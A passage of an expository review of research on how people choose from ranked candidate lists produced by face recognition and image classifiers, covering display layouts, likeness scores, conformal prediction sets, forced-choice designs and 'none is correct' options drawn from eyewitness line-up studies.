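Naser and colleagues used lists of realistic length to test 180 people, with an average age of 24, who were not trained in comparing faces. Each participant studied a target face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50 faces ranked by a face recognition algorithm. Everyone did this ten times, and the target was in five of the ten lists.

The researchers divided the participants into nine groups of 20. Three groups saw the faces in a grid, three saw them four at a time and three saw them one at a time. The paper gives the grid size as eight faces per screen in one place and six in another. Within each layout, one group saw no likeness scores, one saw the scores with an explanation, and one saw the scores with the same explanation and an instruction to ignore them. Police officers sometimes get the same instruction in practice.

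When the target was not in the list, people picked a wrong face from 28% of lists shown as a grid, 41% of lists shown four faces at a time and 40% of lists shown one face at a time. The difference between the grid and four at a time was statistically significant (p = 0.040), but the difference between the grid and one at a time was not (p = 0.076). Layout had no reliable effect on how often people found the target when it was in the list.

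Scores had no significant effect on false picks (p = 0.26). Averaged over the three layouts, the rate was about 31% without scores, 38% with them and 40% with the instruction to ignore them. With only 20 people in each group, a study can easily miss a real difference of that size. The nine groups also varied a good deal:

| Layout, target-absent lists | No scores | Scores shown | Scores shown, with instruction to ignore them |
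|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

In the groups without scores, people who saw one face at a time made fewer false picks than those who saw the grid. The grid had an advantage over that layout only when scores were shown. The test of whether scores changed the effect of layout just missed significance (p = 0.080), so this pattern may be chance. Still, it is a reason to be careful with Naser and colleagues' recommendation that police systems adopt the grid, because they base it on the average over all the score conditions. Research on eyewitness line-ups has mostly linked showing faces one at a time with fewer false picks, the reverse of their overall result.

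The time limit may also have favoured the grid. Participants had three and a half minutes for each search, or about four seconds per face, and had to page through about seven screens with the grid but fifty when the faces appeared one at a time. Officers who use SARI, the Italian police system, have no such limit. They can also see the probe throughout, whereas these participants had to remember it or click on a candidate to see the two faces side by side.

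Those clicks offer a rough test of whether people who compare more are better at rejecting wrong faces. People who opened more side-by-side views made slightly more false picks, both on target-present lists (r = 0.23) and on target-absent ones (r = 0.15). These correlations are weak, accounting for about 5% and 2% of the variation between people, but they give no support to the idea that reviewers who open more comparisons will catch more errors. They also don't show that comparing does harm, because people who remember the target poorly have more need to look again and are also more likely to be wrong.

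Telling people to ignore the scores did not reliably reduce false picks, so this experiment gives police forces that show scores no evidence that such an instruction works. Among people who saw one face at a time, those given the instruction made about 47 side-by-side comparisons over the ten lists, compared with fewer than 30 in the other two groups. They also had the highest rate of false picks in the study. The instruction did not have these effects in the grid. Naser and colleagues infer that the effort of ignoring a number uses up attention, but this is a guess, given the grid result and the fact that they did not measure attention.

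### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

The most thorough remedy is to remove whatever might sway the reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka describe the most cautious version for face searches, which shows candidates in random order without scores or biographical details. They say fingerprint practitioners have "advocated" removing scores and shuffling candidates, citing Gibb and Riemen's *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023), an account of the Dutch national police's fingerprint system. Gibb and Riemen are more tentative. They report that the Dutch police were considering the idea, and they call for more research on how it would affect examiners and operations.

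They worry that if 95% of an algorithm's hits are in first place, examiners may look less carefully at the lower candidates or skip them. Shuffling the candidates would remove the reason to skip any, because the match could be anywhere in the list.

But shuffling the candidates would also discard a lot of information. Suppose a list of twenty candidates contains the correct one half of the time, and the correct one is first in 95% of those cases. The first candidate then has a 47.5% chance of being correct, and each of the other nineteen has a chance of about 0.13%. After shuffling, each candidate has a 2.5% chance. A reviewer who knows the ranking and looks longest at the first candidate is therefore using their time well, though in an experiment this might count as an effect of position.

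Shuffling the list also makes more work for some reviewers. On a target-present list, a reviewer who stops at the match would need 10.5 comparisons on average if the list is shuffled, compared with 1.5 if it is in the algorithm's order. Shuffling adds no work if the rules require a comparison with every candidate, as they did for the examiners in the fingerprint experiments. It also adds none on a target-absent list if the reviewer makes no false pick, because they have to go through all twenty candidates in either order.

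A reviewer cannot tell from the ranking alone whether to accept the first candidate. If only one list in twenty contains the right person, the first candidate is about 360 times as likely to be correct as any particular candidate below it, but it is still wrong 95% of the time. Rank is therefore a good reason to examine a candidate first, but it does not justify a lower standard for calling it a match. Shuffling the list helps prevent reviewers from lowering their standard because of rank, but it also removes their guide to which candidate to examine first.

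No study described here has tested lists that reviewers know are in random order. The reordered fingerprint lists gave candidates misleading ranks and scores, and the examiners did not know the lists had been altered. The rise in missed matches in the second experiment therefore shows that a wrong ranking can do harm, but not whether having no ranking would. A fair trial would give some reviewers ranked lists and others lists they know are shuffled, include lists with and without the target, and count misses as well as false picks.

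Hiding the scores while keeping the order is a milder change. It removes the false precision of a "98%", but neither face experiment found a reliable effect of scores on people's picks. The reviewer would also lose some useful information. Someone who sees only the order can't tell whether the first candidate is far ahead of the second or barely leads, or whether every score is low, which may be a hint that the right person is missing.

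### Revealing the scores after a first judgment

A compromise is to delay the information instead of removing it. The idea comes from *linear sequential unmasking*, a procedure for forensic examiners. Its central rule, according to *Biased and Biasing*, is to start with the evidence, not the suspect. A fingerprint examiner marks the features visible in the probe before seeing the candidate's print. Otherwise, a suspect's clear print may lead the examiner to "find" the same features in a smudged one. In an expanded version, LSU-E, experts work through all the relevant information in order, beginning with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant to the case, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains.

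To apply the procedure to a candidate list, the reviewer could first compare the faces with the probe without seeing the scores, and record a decision. The software would then reveal the scores, and the reviewer could change the decision, but both versions would stay on file. Stewart and Kukucka concede that this wouldn't necessarily prevent bias. But it would let a supervisor or a defence lawyer see if a reviewer had rejected a face and then accepted it after learning that it scored 98.

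An experiment outside image recognition gives some reason to doubt the value of the delay itself. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, most with no experience of the task, to judge how likely a fictitious sex offender was to reoffend. Everyone filled in a short, standardized risk scale, which put the man's risk below average. Some also read irrelevant but damning details, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, either before or after using the scale. The participants then said whether their own estimate would differ from the scale's result. Of those who read the details first, 76% departed from the scale, nearly always upwards, compared with 72% of those who read them afterwards and 48% of those who never saw them.

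Withholding the information helped, but postponing it did not. The parallel with candidate lists is imperfect, because the participants filled in a scale before they read the late details but did not record a judgment. A reviewer who has already written "none is correct" might be less ready to change that answer after seeing a score. Kukucka, who helped devise LSU-E and is an author of the face study, and a colleague have criticized the experiment's validity. In reply, Oberlader and Verschuere, in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, describe their experiment as an initial test of one core part of LSU-E and still call the whole approach promising.

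The closest evidence from images is a face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, in which delaying the advice weakened the influence of both correct and wrong advice. Postponing the likeness scores to prevent false picks could therefore also prevent some correct ones.

The Dutch police already use some of these safeguards. When Gibb and Riemen described the system, the examiner reviewing a candidate list could see each print, its file number and its score, but no name or case history. If that examiner reported a hit, two others analysed the probe independently, and each saw the nominated print only after finishing. Neither could open the other's work. If the first examiner found no match, they adjusted the marked features and searched again. If that failed, a third examiner repeated the process.

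Under this arrangement, the ranking still saves time in the search, but the people who confirm the result don't see it. They aren't entirely independent, because receiving a single print suggests that a colleague thinks it matches. A force could remove that hint by sending the second examiner the whole list, shuffled and without scores, but the examiner would then have to make ten or twenty comparisons instead of one.

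How useful it is to hide the algorithm's ranking depends on what the pick is for. If a detective only needs to know whom to investigate first, the ranking is legitimate information, so there is little point in hiding it. If a court will hear the match as an expert's opinion, that opinion has to rest on the images. Otherwise, as Stewart and Kukucka warn, the court may count the same evidence twice, once as the software's result and again as the opinion of an expert already influenced by that result.

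## How many candidates to show, and whether to allow an answer outside the list

A reviewer cannot pick the right answer if the ranked list leaves it out, but a longer list also has more wrong faces or labels to examine and possibly choose. As in a face search, the chance of success is the share of lists that contain the right answer multiplied by how often the reviewer picks it from those lists.

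A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, but it usually makes the reviewer less likely to pick that answer when it is there. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two imaginary reviewers at the extremes. One always recognizes the right answer when it is on the list, so lengthening the list never lowers their chance of success. The other picks at random, so their chance of success is the probability that the list includes the right answer, divided by the number of candidates.

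Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, used a classifier with 1,000 labels that ranked the right one first for 82.5% of ordinary photographs and in the top ten for 97.9%. Showing ten labels instead of one would raise the perfect reviewer's accuracy from 82.5% to 97.9% and lower the random reviewer's to under 10%. A real reviewer shown ten labels has to pick the right one from more than 84% of the lists that include it to do better than accepting the first label every time.

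The first factor also grows more and more slowly. With that classifier, the second to tenth labels add 15.4 percentage points, and the other 990 add 2.1. Face searches can show the same pattern. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using photographs of himself from other years. For most of the photographs, including one in full profile, the portrait ranked first. For one of the few difficult photographs, only one algorithm found the portrait, in 15th place, and for another the portrait was outside the first 50.

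### Lists of a hundred faces

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied how many candidates people had to look through to find an unfamiliar face. The first experiment tested inexperienced reviewers and the second tested experienced ones. In both groups, lists of 100 faces led to more false picks, fewer hits, lower confidence and slower decisions. The effect of length was large, though it varied with the operational setting.

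The increase in false picks is expected, since a longer list has more look-alikes. The loss of hits is a bigger problem, because the purpose of a long list is to find more people. Suppose that lengthening a list raises the share of searches in which it includes the right person from 90% to 95%, and that reviewers pick that person from 80% of the shorter lists that include them. If reviewers pick the right person from fewer than about 76% of the longer lists that include them, they will find fewer people than before.

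Heyer and colleagues also found that accurate answers came quickly, and that reviewers whose search had failed went on to guess, often wrongly. This can be true even though Dror and Wertheim found that short fingerprint comparisons tended to be wrong. Dror and Wertheim timed how long an examiner looked at one matching print, and a person can study the right candidate carefully and still answer quickly if they then stop searching. If late picks are often guesses, a police force could send them to a second reviewer, or tell staff to record "none is correct" when they have gone through the whole list without finding a match.

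### How conformal prediction sets the length

Any fixed length will be too long for easy images and too short for some hard ones. Prediction sets vary in length instead, and *conformal prediction* is a popular method of building them. The developer chooses a target, such as 90%, for how often the list should contain the right label, and the method works out which labels to keep for each image. Statisticians call this rate the *coverage*. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which has four steps:

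1. Set aside some images with known labels that the classifier did not see in training. These are the *calibration images*. Suppose there are 19.
2. Run the classifier on each one and compute a score: 1 minus the class probability of the true label. A true label with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.8.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration images and an accepted error rate of α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 19 images and a 90% target, that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
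4. For a new image, keep every label that scores 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives four labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains the first two. If one label has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that label. If six labels have probabilities of 0.22, 0.20, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, the set contains the first four. If ten labels each have a probability of 0.10, the set is empty.

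If the new image and the 19 calibration images all come from the same source, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th, counting from the smallest. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case it is no higher than the threshold and the true label is in the set. This guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but its sets will be long.

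The number of calibration images matters too. With fewer than nine, a 90% coverage target cannot be met unless the candidate set contains every label. Even with 19, about one calibration sample in twelve would give a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of new images. The gap between the target and the real coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration images, so developers prefer hundreds or thousands.

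### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many images and does not apply to the individual image on the screen. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 images are easy and their sets always contain the right label, while the sets for the other 200 contain it only half the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but a reviewer with a hard image has a 50% chance of seeing a set without the right label. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe the method as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

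Coverage can vary between labels in the same way. A system that names species could reach 90% coverage overall while usually leaving a rare beetle off its list.

The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration images and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. A new camera, a different hospital or a change of season can violate this condition. The guarantee can also fail when an image's correct label is not among the classifier's labels, because no threshold can include a label the classifier doesn't have.

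Finally, the guarantee applies to the set, not to the person's choice from it. A prediction set doesn't show which label is most credible unless the designer adds an order or probabilities, which bring back the influences the set was supposed to replace.

### One label, ten labels or a prediction set

Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 American adults online and divided them into four groups of 150. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels, and earned 25 cents for every correct answer. One group worked without predictions. A second saw the classifier's top label and its probability, and a third saw the top ten labels with their probabilities. The fourth saw a prediction set with a 95% target, listed in order of probability but without the numbers. Everyone could ignore any suggestions and search all 1,000 labels by keyword or through a tree of categories.

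Four of each person's photographs were normal. The researchers had corrupted the other twelve with severe blur, snow or frost, so the coverage guarantee no longer held. They also balanced easy and hard photographs, and shorter and longer sets.

Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. Help of any kind was therefore worth more than 20 points, and the choice between the three displays no more than three. The small overall differences conceal larger ones in both directions:

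| Photographs | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, normal, with sets averaging 8 labels | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Easy, corrupted | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, corrupted, with sets averaging 30 labels | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, corrupted, with sets averaging 91 labels | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On hard corrupted photographs, the prediction sets grew long enough to contain the right label for nine photographs in ten, far more than the ten-label lists did. On easy corrupted photographs, all three displays always included the right label, and people did worst with the prediction sets. Length only partly explains this, since half of those photographs had sets averaging only five labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the class probabilities helped the people who could see them.

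The last row of the table is the most relevant to the argument for ranked lists. For those ten photographs, the classifier's top label was right once and its ten-label list contained the right label twice. People labelled 52% correctly with no predictions, 41% with one label and 30% with ten, although the longer list was more likely to contain the right label. So people found the right answer more often after a single wrong suggestion than after a list of mostly wrong ones. This is close to a fair test of a single answer against a list, but it covers only ten photographs. In the row above, the single label was never right, the ten-label list contained the right answer for six photographs in ten, and people did better with the list.

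How people used the search tools fits this reading. About 60% of those who saw one label said they used the category tree to find a better match, compared with 23% and 28% in the other two groups. On normal photographs, 39% of the one-label group took all their answers from the suggestions, compared with 95% of the ten-label group and 90% of those with prediction sets. Part of the difference is reasonable, because people have no reason to look elsewhere when the list contains the right answer.

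People often chose a wrong label even though the right one was shown. When they answered wrongly on normal photographs, the right label had been on the ten-label list about 80% of the time and in the prediction set about 60% of the time. On hard normal photographs, accuracy with prediction sets fell from 74% when the sets averaged 8 labels to 53% when they averaged more than 50, even though the sets contained the right label equally often. The photographs with long sets were probably also harder for people, so length may not explain the whole drop.

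### Three labels or a shorter set

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found clearer support for prediction sets. They ran one experiment with images and two with text. In each, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a prediction set. They matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and showed neither ranks nor probabilities, so the lists differed only in their length and whether it varied.

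The images showed everyday objects from awkward angles, and each stayed on screen for 0.22 seconds. Participants then chose from 20 labels and learned the correct answer after every trial. The top three labels included the correct one for 95.0% of the test images. The prediction sets included it for 94.1%, but averaged only 1.68 labels.

People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with three labels, by about half a standard deviation of participants' scores (p = 0.01). The three-label list was not reliably better than no help (p = 0.1). All three groups, including the unaided one, were more accurate than the model alone (83.3%). In one of the text experiments, where people identified the emotion in an online comment, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three labels, both lower than the model's 67.2%.

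Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method, which produced fewer one-label sets, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and accuracy fell to 56.9%. When they repeated the image task with a weaker model, prediction sets lost more of their benefit than three-label lists did, again because fewer sets had only one label. So the study supports naming one answer when the model is confident, which isn't quite the same as making people compare alternatives.

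The people with prediction sets chose from them 95% of the time, very close to the stated coverage of 94%. This match does not show that they chose outside the set when it lacked the correct answer, and it is less impressive because they had seen the coverage figure on every trial. In the emotion task, the wording was "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels listed, which presents an average as a fact about one comment. On objects that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and buckets, its suggestions tended to make people do worse than those working alone.

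The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. When Zhang and colleagues compared sets of about 8 labels with ten-label lists on hard normal photographs, the sets did better, as they did in the study by Cresswell and colleagues. But with 1,000 possible labels and deliberately damaged photographs, many of Zhang and colleagues' sets were far longer than ten labels. Cresswell and colleagues used 20 possible labels and a good model, which kept their sets below two labels on average. Zhang and colleagues also withheld probabilities only from the prediction-set group and chose their photographs so that long sets were common. In both studies, a prediction set helped when it was shorter than the fixed list at similar coverage, or when it contained the right answer much more often.

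### Forcing a choice from the set

Participants in both experiments could give an answer that was not on the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested what happens when people have to choose from the list. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online, who identified what was in 1,200 photographs. The 16 possible labels included chair, bicycle, elephant and bear. With visual noise added to the photographs, unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

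The researchers used 120 of the photographs for calibration. Then, for every photograph, they worked out every set of labels that a threshold could produce, from the top label alone to all 16, and turned the sets into multiple-choice questions. The *strict* version offered only the labels in the set. The *lenient* version added "Other", which let people choose any of the remaining labels. If a set was empty, both versions allowed all 16.

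The strict version gave higher accuracy at every coverage target in the useful range. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez show the size of the advantage only in a graph, without stating a number. At very low targets, so many sets were empty that accuracy under both versions approached that of people working alone.

They explain the result by pointing out that, in the lenient version, cases where the set contained the right label but the person answered wrongly always outnumbered cases where the set lacked the right label but the person found it anyway. But this comparison overstates how much "Other" hurts accuracy, because the wrong answers include people who picked a wrong label from the set, which a forced choice would not have prevented. The strict version's higher accuracy is better evidence that "Other" hurts.

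The data also let the researchers look for the best coverage target, which need not be a round number like 90%. Trying every target on enough people would be slow, so they assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from a smaller set that contained it, and that someone who misses it would also have missed it in a larger set. Under this assumption, one answer shows what would have happened with many other sets. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. On average, though, people were more accurate with smaller sets, as the assumption implies, except on the easiest photographs. When the researchers scrambled the data to violate the assumption on every photograph, the target their method chose still led to accuracy only 3.8% lower than the best target did.

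### When a forced choice makes sense

People in this experiment were more often right without the freedom to refuse the listed labels, although that freedom is considered a safeguard in the case for ranked lists. When the set had only one label, the strict version left them nothing to decide. Part of the strict version's success therefore came from taking decisions away from people who were less accurate on their own than the classifier.

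The arithmetic shows what the result depends on. Let c be the share of non-empty sets that contain the right label. Let h₁ be how often people pick it from those sets when forced to choose, and h₂ how often they pick it when "Other" is available. Let r be how often they find the right label elsewhere when the set lacks it. Forcing a choice gives higher accuracy if

c × (h₁ − h₂) > (1 − c) × r

Suppose people can find a missing label 40% of the time. If 95% of sets contain the right label, the strict version is more accurate once "Other" lowers the hit rate on those sets by a little over two points. If only 70% of sets contain it, "Other" would have to lower the hit rate by 17 points. The strict version can therefore help with a good, well-calibrated classifier but would do harm if a change of camera greatly reduced the classifier's coverage, and users could not correct the errors even if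 they saw them.

The result also depends on a closed list of labels. Every photograph in the experiment showed one of 16 known things, so some label was always right. In a police search, the right person may not be in the gallery, and then a forced choice is always wrong. "Other" is also not quite the same as "none is correct", because people who chose it still had to name something. A wrong guess from the remaining labels counted as an error, even where a rejection might have been the right response.

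The study measured success by average accuracy, with all mistakes weighted equally. But a hospital might accept a few more errors overall if doctors could then name a dangerous disease that the software had left out. The participants were also members of the public, and a specialist may be much better at finding a missing label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for tests with experts such as doctors, but say these would be expensive, since their own study cost £7,150 without any experts.

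### Later work on restricting and withholding suggestions

The same group has since applied the idea outside image recognition. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. At each step, an AI limited which burning squares the player could choose. With the best degree of restriction, players did about 30% better than people playing freely and more than 2% better than the AI alone. Beating the AI alone is the stronger result, because it means the players' own choices improved the outcome. But people played either with the AI's restrictions or with no AI at all, so the experiment does not show what would happen if players could step outside the restrictions. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends forced choice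 to several people judging the same image, but its evidence comes from simulated choices.

Two studies suggest that people seldom make good use of the freedom to go beyond an AI's suggestions, though neither involved a search through images. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions saw responses from two AI systems, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both. They were usually right to accept an AI's answer, since the teams scored 81.7% and people alone scored little more than a third. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing its top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 items it had got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it had got wrong. On those 76, people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not, so a second candidate was evidently not enough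 to make them suspicious of the first.

If wrong suggestions are so hard to resist, a system could keep them back. Zhang and colleagues proposed this for hard, damaged photographs, on which people did as well alone as with a long prediction set. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, turn the proposal into a rule. For each case, they estimate

value of information = risk of a human error without the suggestion − risk with it

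and show the suggestion only if the value is positive and, where showing it is costly, among the highest. On benchmark data, this did better than always or never showing suggestions. In two experiments with people, the rule did better than letting participants decide when to see the suggestion, or about equally well, depending on the task. People seem to have followed advice less often when it simply appeared than when they had asked for it, which may have cost the rule some of its advantage. It also needs earlier data on how people decide with and without help, and a police force that never learns which of its picks were wrong would struggle to supply them.

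*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) makes long sets easier to read by replacing a run of similar labels with a broader one, as a naturalist might record a genus when the species is unclear. Only its own researchers judged the results, comparing 500 pairs of sets in each of two collections. For images, they preferred ordinary sets when these were short, and broader labels when the researchers were unsure or the categories were very fine, but they found a label as broad as "object" useless.

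*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reverses the order of work by having the person propose a set of plausible answers, which the AI then refines. If the person's set includes the right answer, the AI must have a high probability of keeping it. This rule addresses the main danger of a forced choice, that the software may exclude an answer the person would have got right. The method suits tasks in which people can name likely answers before seeing any suggestions, which naturalists can often do but police officers rarely can.

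## The "none is correct" option and how often people use it

If the screen has a single "none" button, the record doesn't show whether the user had another answer in mind or how certain they were that the right one was missing. A naturalist who rejects a list of species often has another name in mind, but a police officer who rejects a list of faces rarely does, and may not even be certain that the right face is missing.

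### Four meanings of one button

Suppose the software returns fifty faces for a still of a shop robber, and the officer presses "none". Perhaps every face plainly belongs to someone else, or perhaps the still is too blurred to compare with anything. The twelfth face may look like the robber, but not enough for the officer to say so. Or the officer may recognize the robber as a man they arrested last year, whose photograph is not on the list. Each of these calls for a different next step:

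| What the reviewer means | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The right answer is not on the list | Search again with another picture, wider filters or another gallery, and record only that the person was not among these candidates |
| The image is too poor to judge | Look for a better image, and do not count the list as rejected |
| I am unsure | Give the list to a second reviewer without the first one's opinion |
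| I know another answer | Record the name and the reason for it, compare that person with the probe, and find out why the search missed them |

Ideally, an examiner should reject an image that is too poor before running a search. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which the FBI created to set standards for comparing faces, recommends that examiners first decide whether an image has enough detail, according to Yuen's thesis *Face Matching Lineups* (2024). An officer who sees fifty candidates before checking the image may find a resemblance that it is not detailed enough to support.

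An "unsure" answer is hard to classify as a match or a non-match. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018), people rated each candidate on a five-point scale with "unsure" in the middle. One of the paper's analyses counts "unsure" as a match and another counts it as a non-match. A police force that used such a scale would have to make the same choice. Counting "unsure" as a match would lead it to investigate more innocent people, while counting it as a non-match would let more robbers go.

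The "Other" option lowered accuracy in the labelling experiment, where it made people name something even when they could only guess. An officer who recognizes a robber from last year, by contrast, has information that the software lacks.

Most experiments with lists of faces have offered only one way to refuse, so the rejections they report probably include some doubts and guesses.

### Warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent

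Psychologists have studied refusals to choose for much longer in eyewitness line-ups, where a witness looks at several people and says which, if any, committed the crime. The long-standing explanation for false picks is *relative judgment*, in which the witness picks whoever looks most like the culprit. Colloff, Wade and Strange compare this to a student choosing the multiple-choice option that looks most like the right answer. A witness making an *absolute judgment* would compare each person with their memory of the culprit and choose nobody if none came close enough.

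One remedy is to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the line-up. Wells, Small and colleagues recommended this warning on behalf of a subcommittee that American legal psychologists set up in 1996. Steblay (1997), in *Social Influence in Eyewitness Recall*, combined the results of the experiments on line-up instructions. Instructions that implied the culprit was present greatly reduced accuracy when the culprit was absent, but their average effect was close to zero when the culprit was present.

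A later update covers 16 experiments with about 3,200 witnesses. *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides on the US National Academies' website, gives its average rates:

| Witness's choice | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit absent: any wrong person | 70% | 43% |
| Culprit absent: the innocent suspect | 40% | 19% |
| Culprit present: the culprit | 59% | 54% |
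| Culprit present: a filler | 26% | 15% |

The warning's effect, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), was 0.31 on wrong picks from line-ups without the culprit and 0.05 on correct picks from line-ups with the culprit.

The warning raised correct rejections from 30% to 57%. If the averages come from comparable experiments, it also raised wrong rejections, where the culprit was present, from 15% to 31%. Of those 16 extra rejections per hundred, 11 replaced choices of a filler and 5 replaced choices of the culprit.

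Those five started a long dispute. Clark (2005), in *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification*, re-examined the studies in Steblay's review and found that witnesses identified the culprit more often when the instructions were biased, so an unbiased warning loses some correct identifications. A wider review, *Costs and Benefits of Eyewitness Identification Reform*, found similar trade-offs in nearly every reform that reduces false identifications. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Wrongful Convictions Can Be Reduced Through Science, But Tradeoffs Exist*, Wells, Steblay and a colleague replied that the lost identifications do not matter because witnesses had made them under the influence of suggestion. Clark (2012), in *Eyewitness Identification Reform*, answered that neither theorists nor policymakers had considered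 the loss properly.

The reply from Wells and his co-authors is stronger for witnesses than for people who review candidate lists. A witness's lucky guess can reach a jury as evidence, where it deserves no weight. An officer's lucky guess only suggests whom to investigate, and it helps solve the crime if the suspect turns out to have the stolen goods. But an officer who guesses also sends colleagues after innocent people, so the value of the lucky guesses depends on how many wrong ones come with them.

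Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues, in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, also argue that researchers had focused on the benefits of the reforms and discounted their drawbacks. They separate *discriminability*, how well people tell the guilty from the innocent, from *response bias*, how readily they choose anyone at all. A warning could reduce false picks just by making witnesses more reluctant to choose. Wrong picks fell much more than correct ones, but reluctance alone could explain this, because the witnesses who change their answer are probably those who would otherwise have guessed, and most guesses among six people are wrong.

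Stewart and Kukucka recommend the same warning for people who use face recognition. They also suggest showing the candidates one at a time to discourage relative judgment. In line-up experiments, this reduced false picks from 54% to 32% and correct picks from 52% to 44%, according to the *Meta-Analyses* slides. But Naser and colleagues found no such advantage with lists of fifty faces, so the benefit seen with witnesses may not extend to reviewers.

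### A silhouette to point at

Children find it particularly hard to say that the culprit is not there. Zajac and Karageorge (2009), in *The wildcard*, tried to make them more willing to reject a line-up by adding a silhouetted head with a question mark over it. Children could then reject the line-up by pointing at a picture, just as they would to identify the culprit. In early tests, this halved the chance that children would pick the wrong person and did not affect correct picks, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Wild card proves its worth*. Havard and Memon (2013), in *The Mystery Man Can Help Reduce False Identification for Child Witnesses*, tested a similar figure in video line-ups with children aged 5 to 11 and concluded that it can help reduce false identifications.

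The wildcard looks better than the warning because it seems to have no drawback. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* reanalyses an experiment by Karageorge and Zajac in which the wildcard increased correct rejections but not false ones. If the wildcard had only made children less inclined to guess, both should have risen. The reanalysis therefore attributes the improvement to children noticing more often that the culprit was missing.

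However, making refusal visible may explain less of the benefit than the early results suggested. *Improving children's performance on photographic line‐ups* tested 237 children aged 7 to 11 with a silhouette that matched the culprit's outline, one that did not, a question mark alone, or no wildcard. Only the matching silhouette improved performance when the culprit was absent. With eight groups of about 30 children, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the other wildcards. But if the result is right, some children may have treated the silhouette as another possible culprit and chosen it because it looked close enough.

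That would be a poor basis for redesigning a police screen. A large question mark next to fifty photographs does not have an outline like the robber's. Officers are also adults who know they may refuse, and Baker and Bindemann found that changing the wording of the refusal had no effect when people compared pairs of faces. Nobody seems to have tested a wildcard with adults reviewing a candidate list.

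### Comparing pictures instead of remembering a face

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) quotes a legal definition in which an eyewitness "testifies from memory". A reviewer, by contrast, usually has the probe on the screen and can look at it as often as necessary. This should make absolute judgment easier, since the reviewer can compare each candidate with the picture rather than with a fading memory.

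Offering a "none is correct" option does not make rejection easy. Yuen asked 541 students to identify people in blurred stills from staged crime videos. The students saw one police-style photograph in half of the trials and six photographs of similar-looking people in the other half. The photographs included the culprit half the time. Students could always say that nobody matched, and the instructions told them that suspects might be innocent.

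| Student's answer | One photograph | Six photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit absent: correct rejection | 80% | 41% |
| Culprit absent: wrong pick | 20% | 59% |
| Culprit present: correct pick | 83% | 65% |
| Culprit present: wrong pick | not possible | 22% |
| Culprit present: wrong rejection | 17% | 13% |

This is the most direct comparison of one face with several, because each of the six faces served in turn as the single photograph. If students had judged the six faces separately, with a 20% chance of error each time, they would have picked someone from about 74% of the culprit-absent line-ups (1 − 0.8⁶). They actually picked someone from 59%. A longer list therefore seems to have made them stricter about each face, but not strict enough to offset the five extra chances of error.

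The comparison is somewhat unfair to lists. The single photograph was chosen at random from the six, whereas a system that gives one answer would show the closest look-alike, which people would accept more often. The experiment also used no software, so it measures the effect of a list without any automation bias. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the claim that people will catch more errors if they are shown several candidates and can reject them all.

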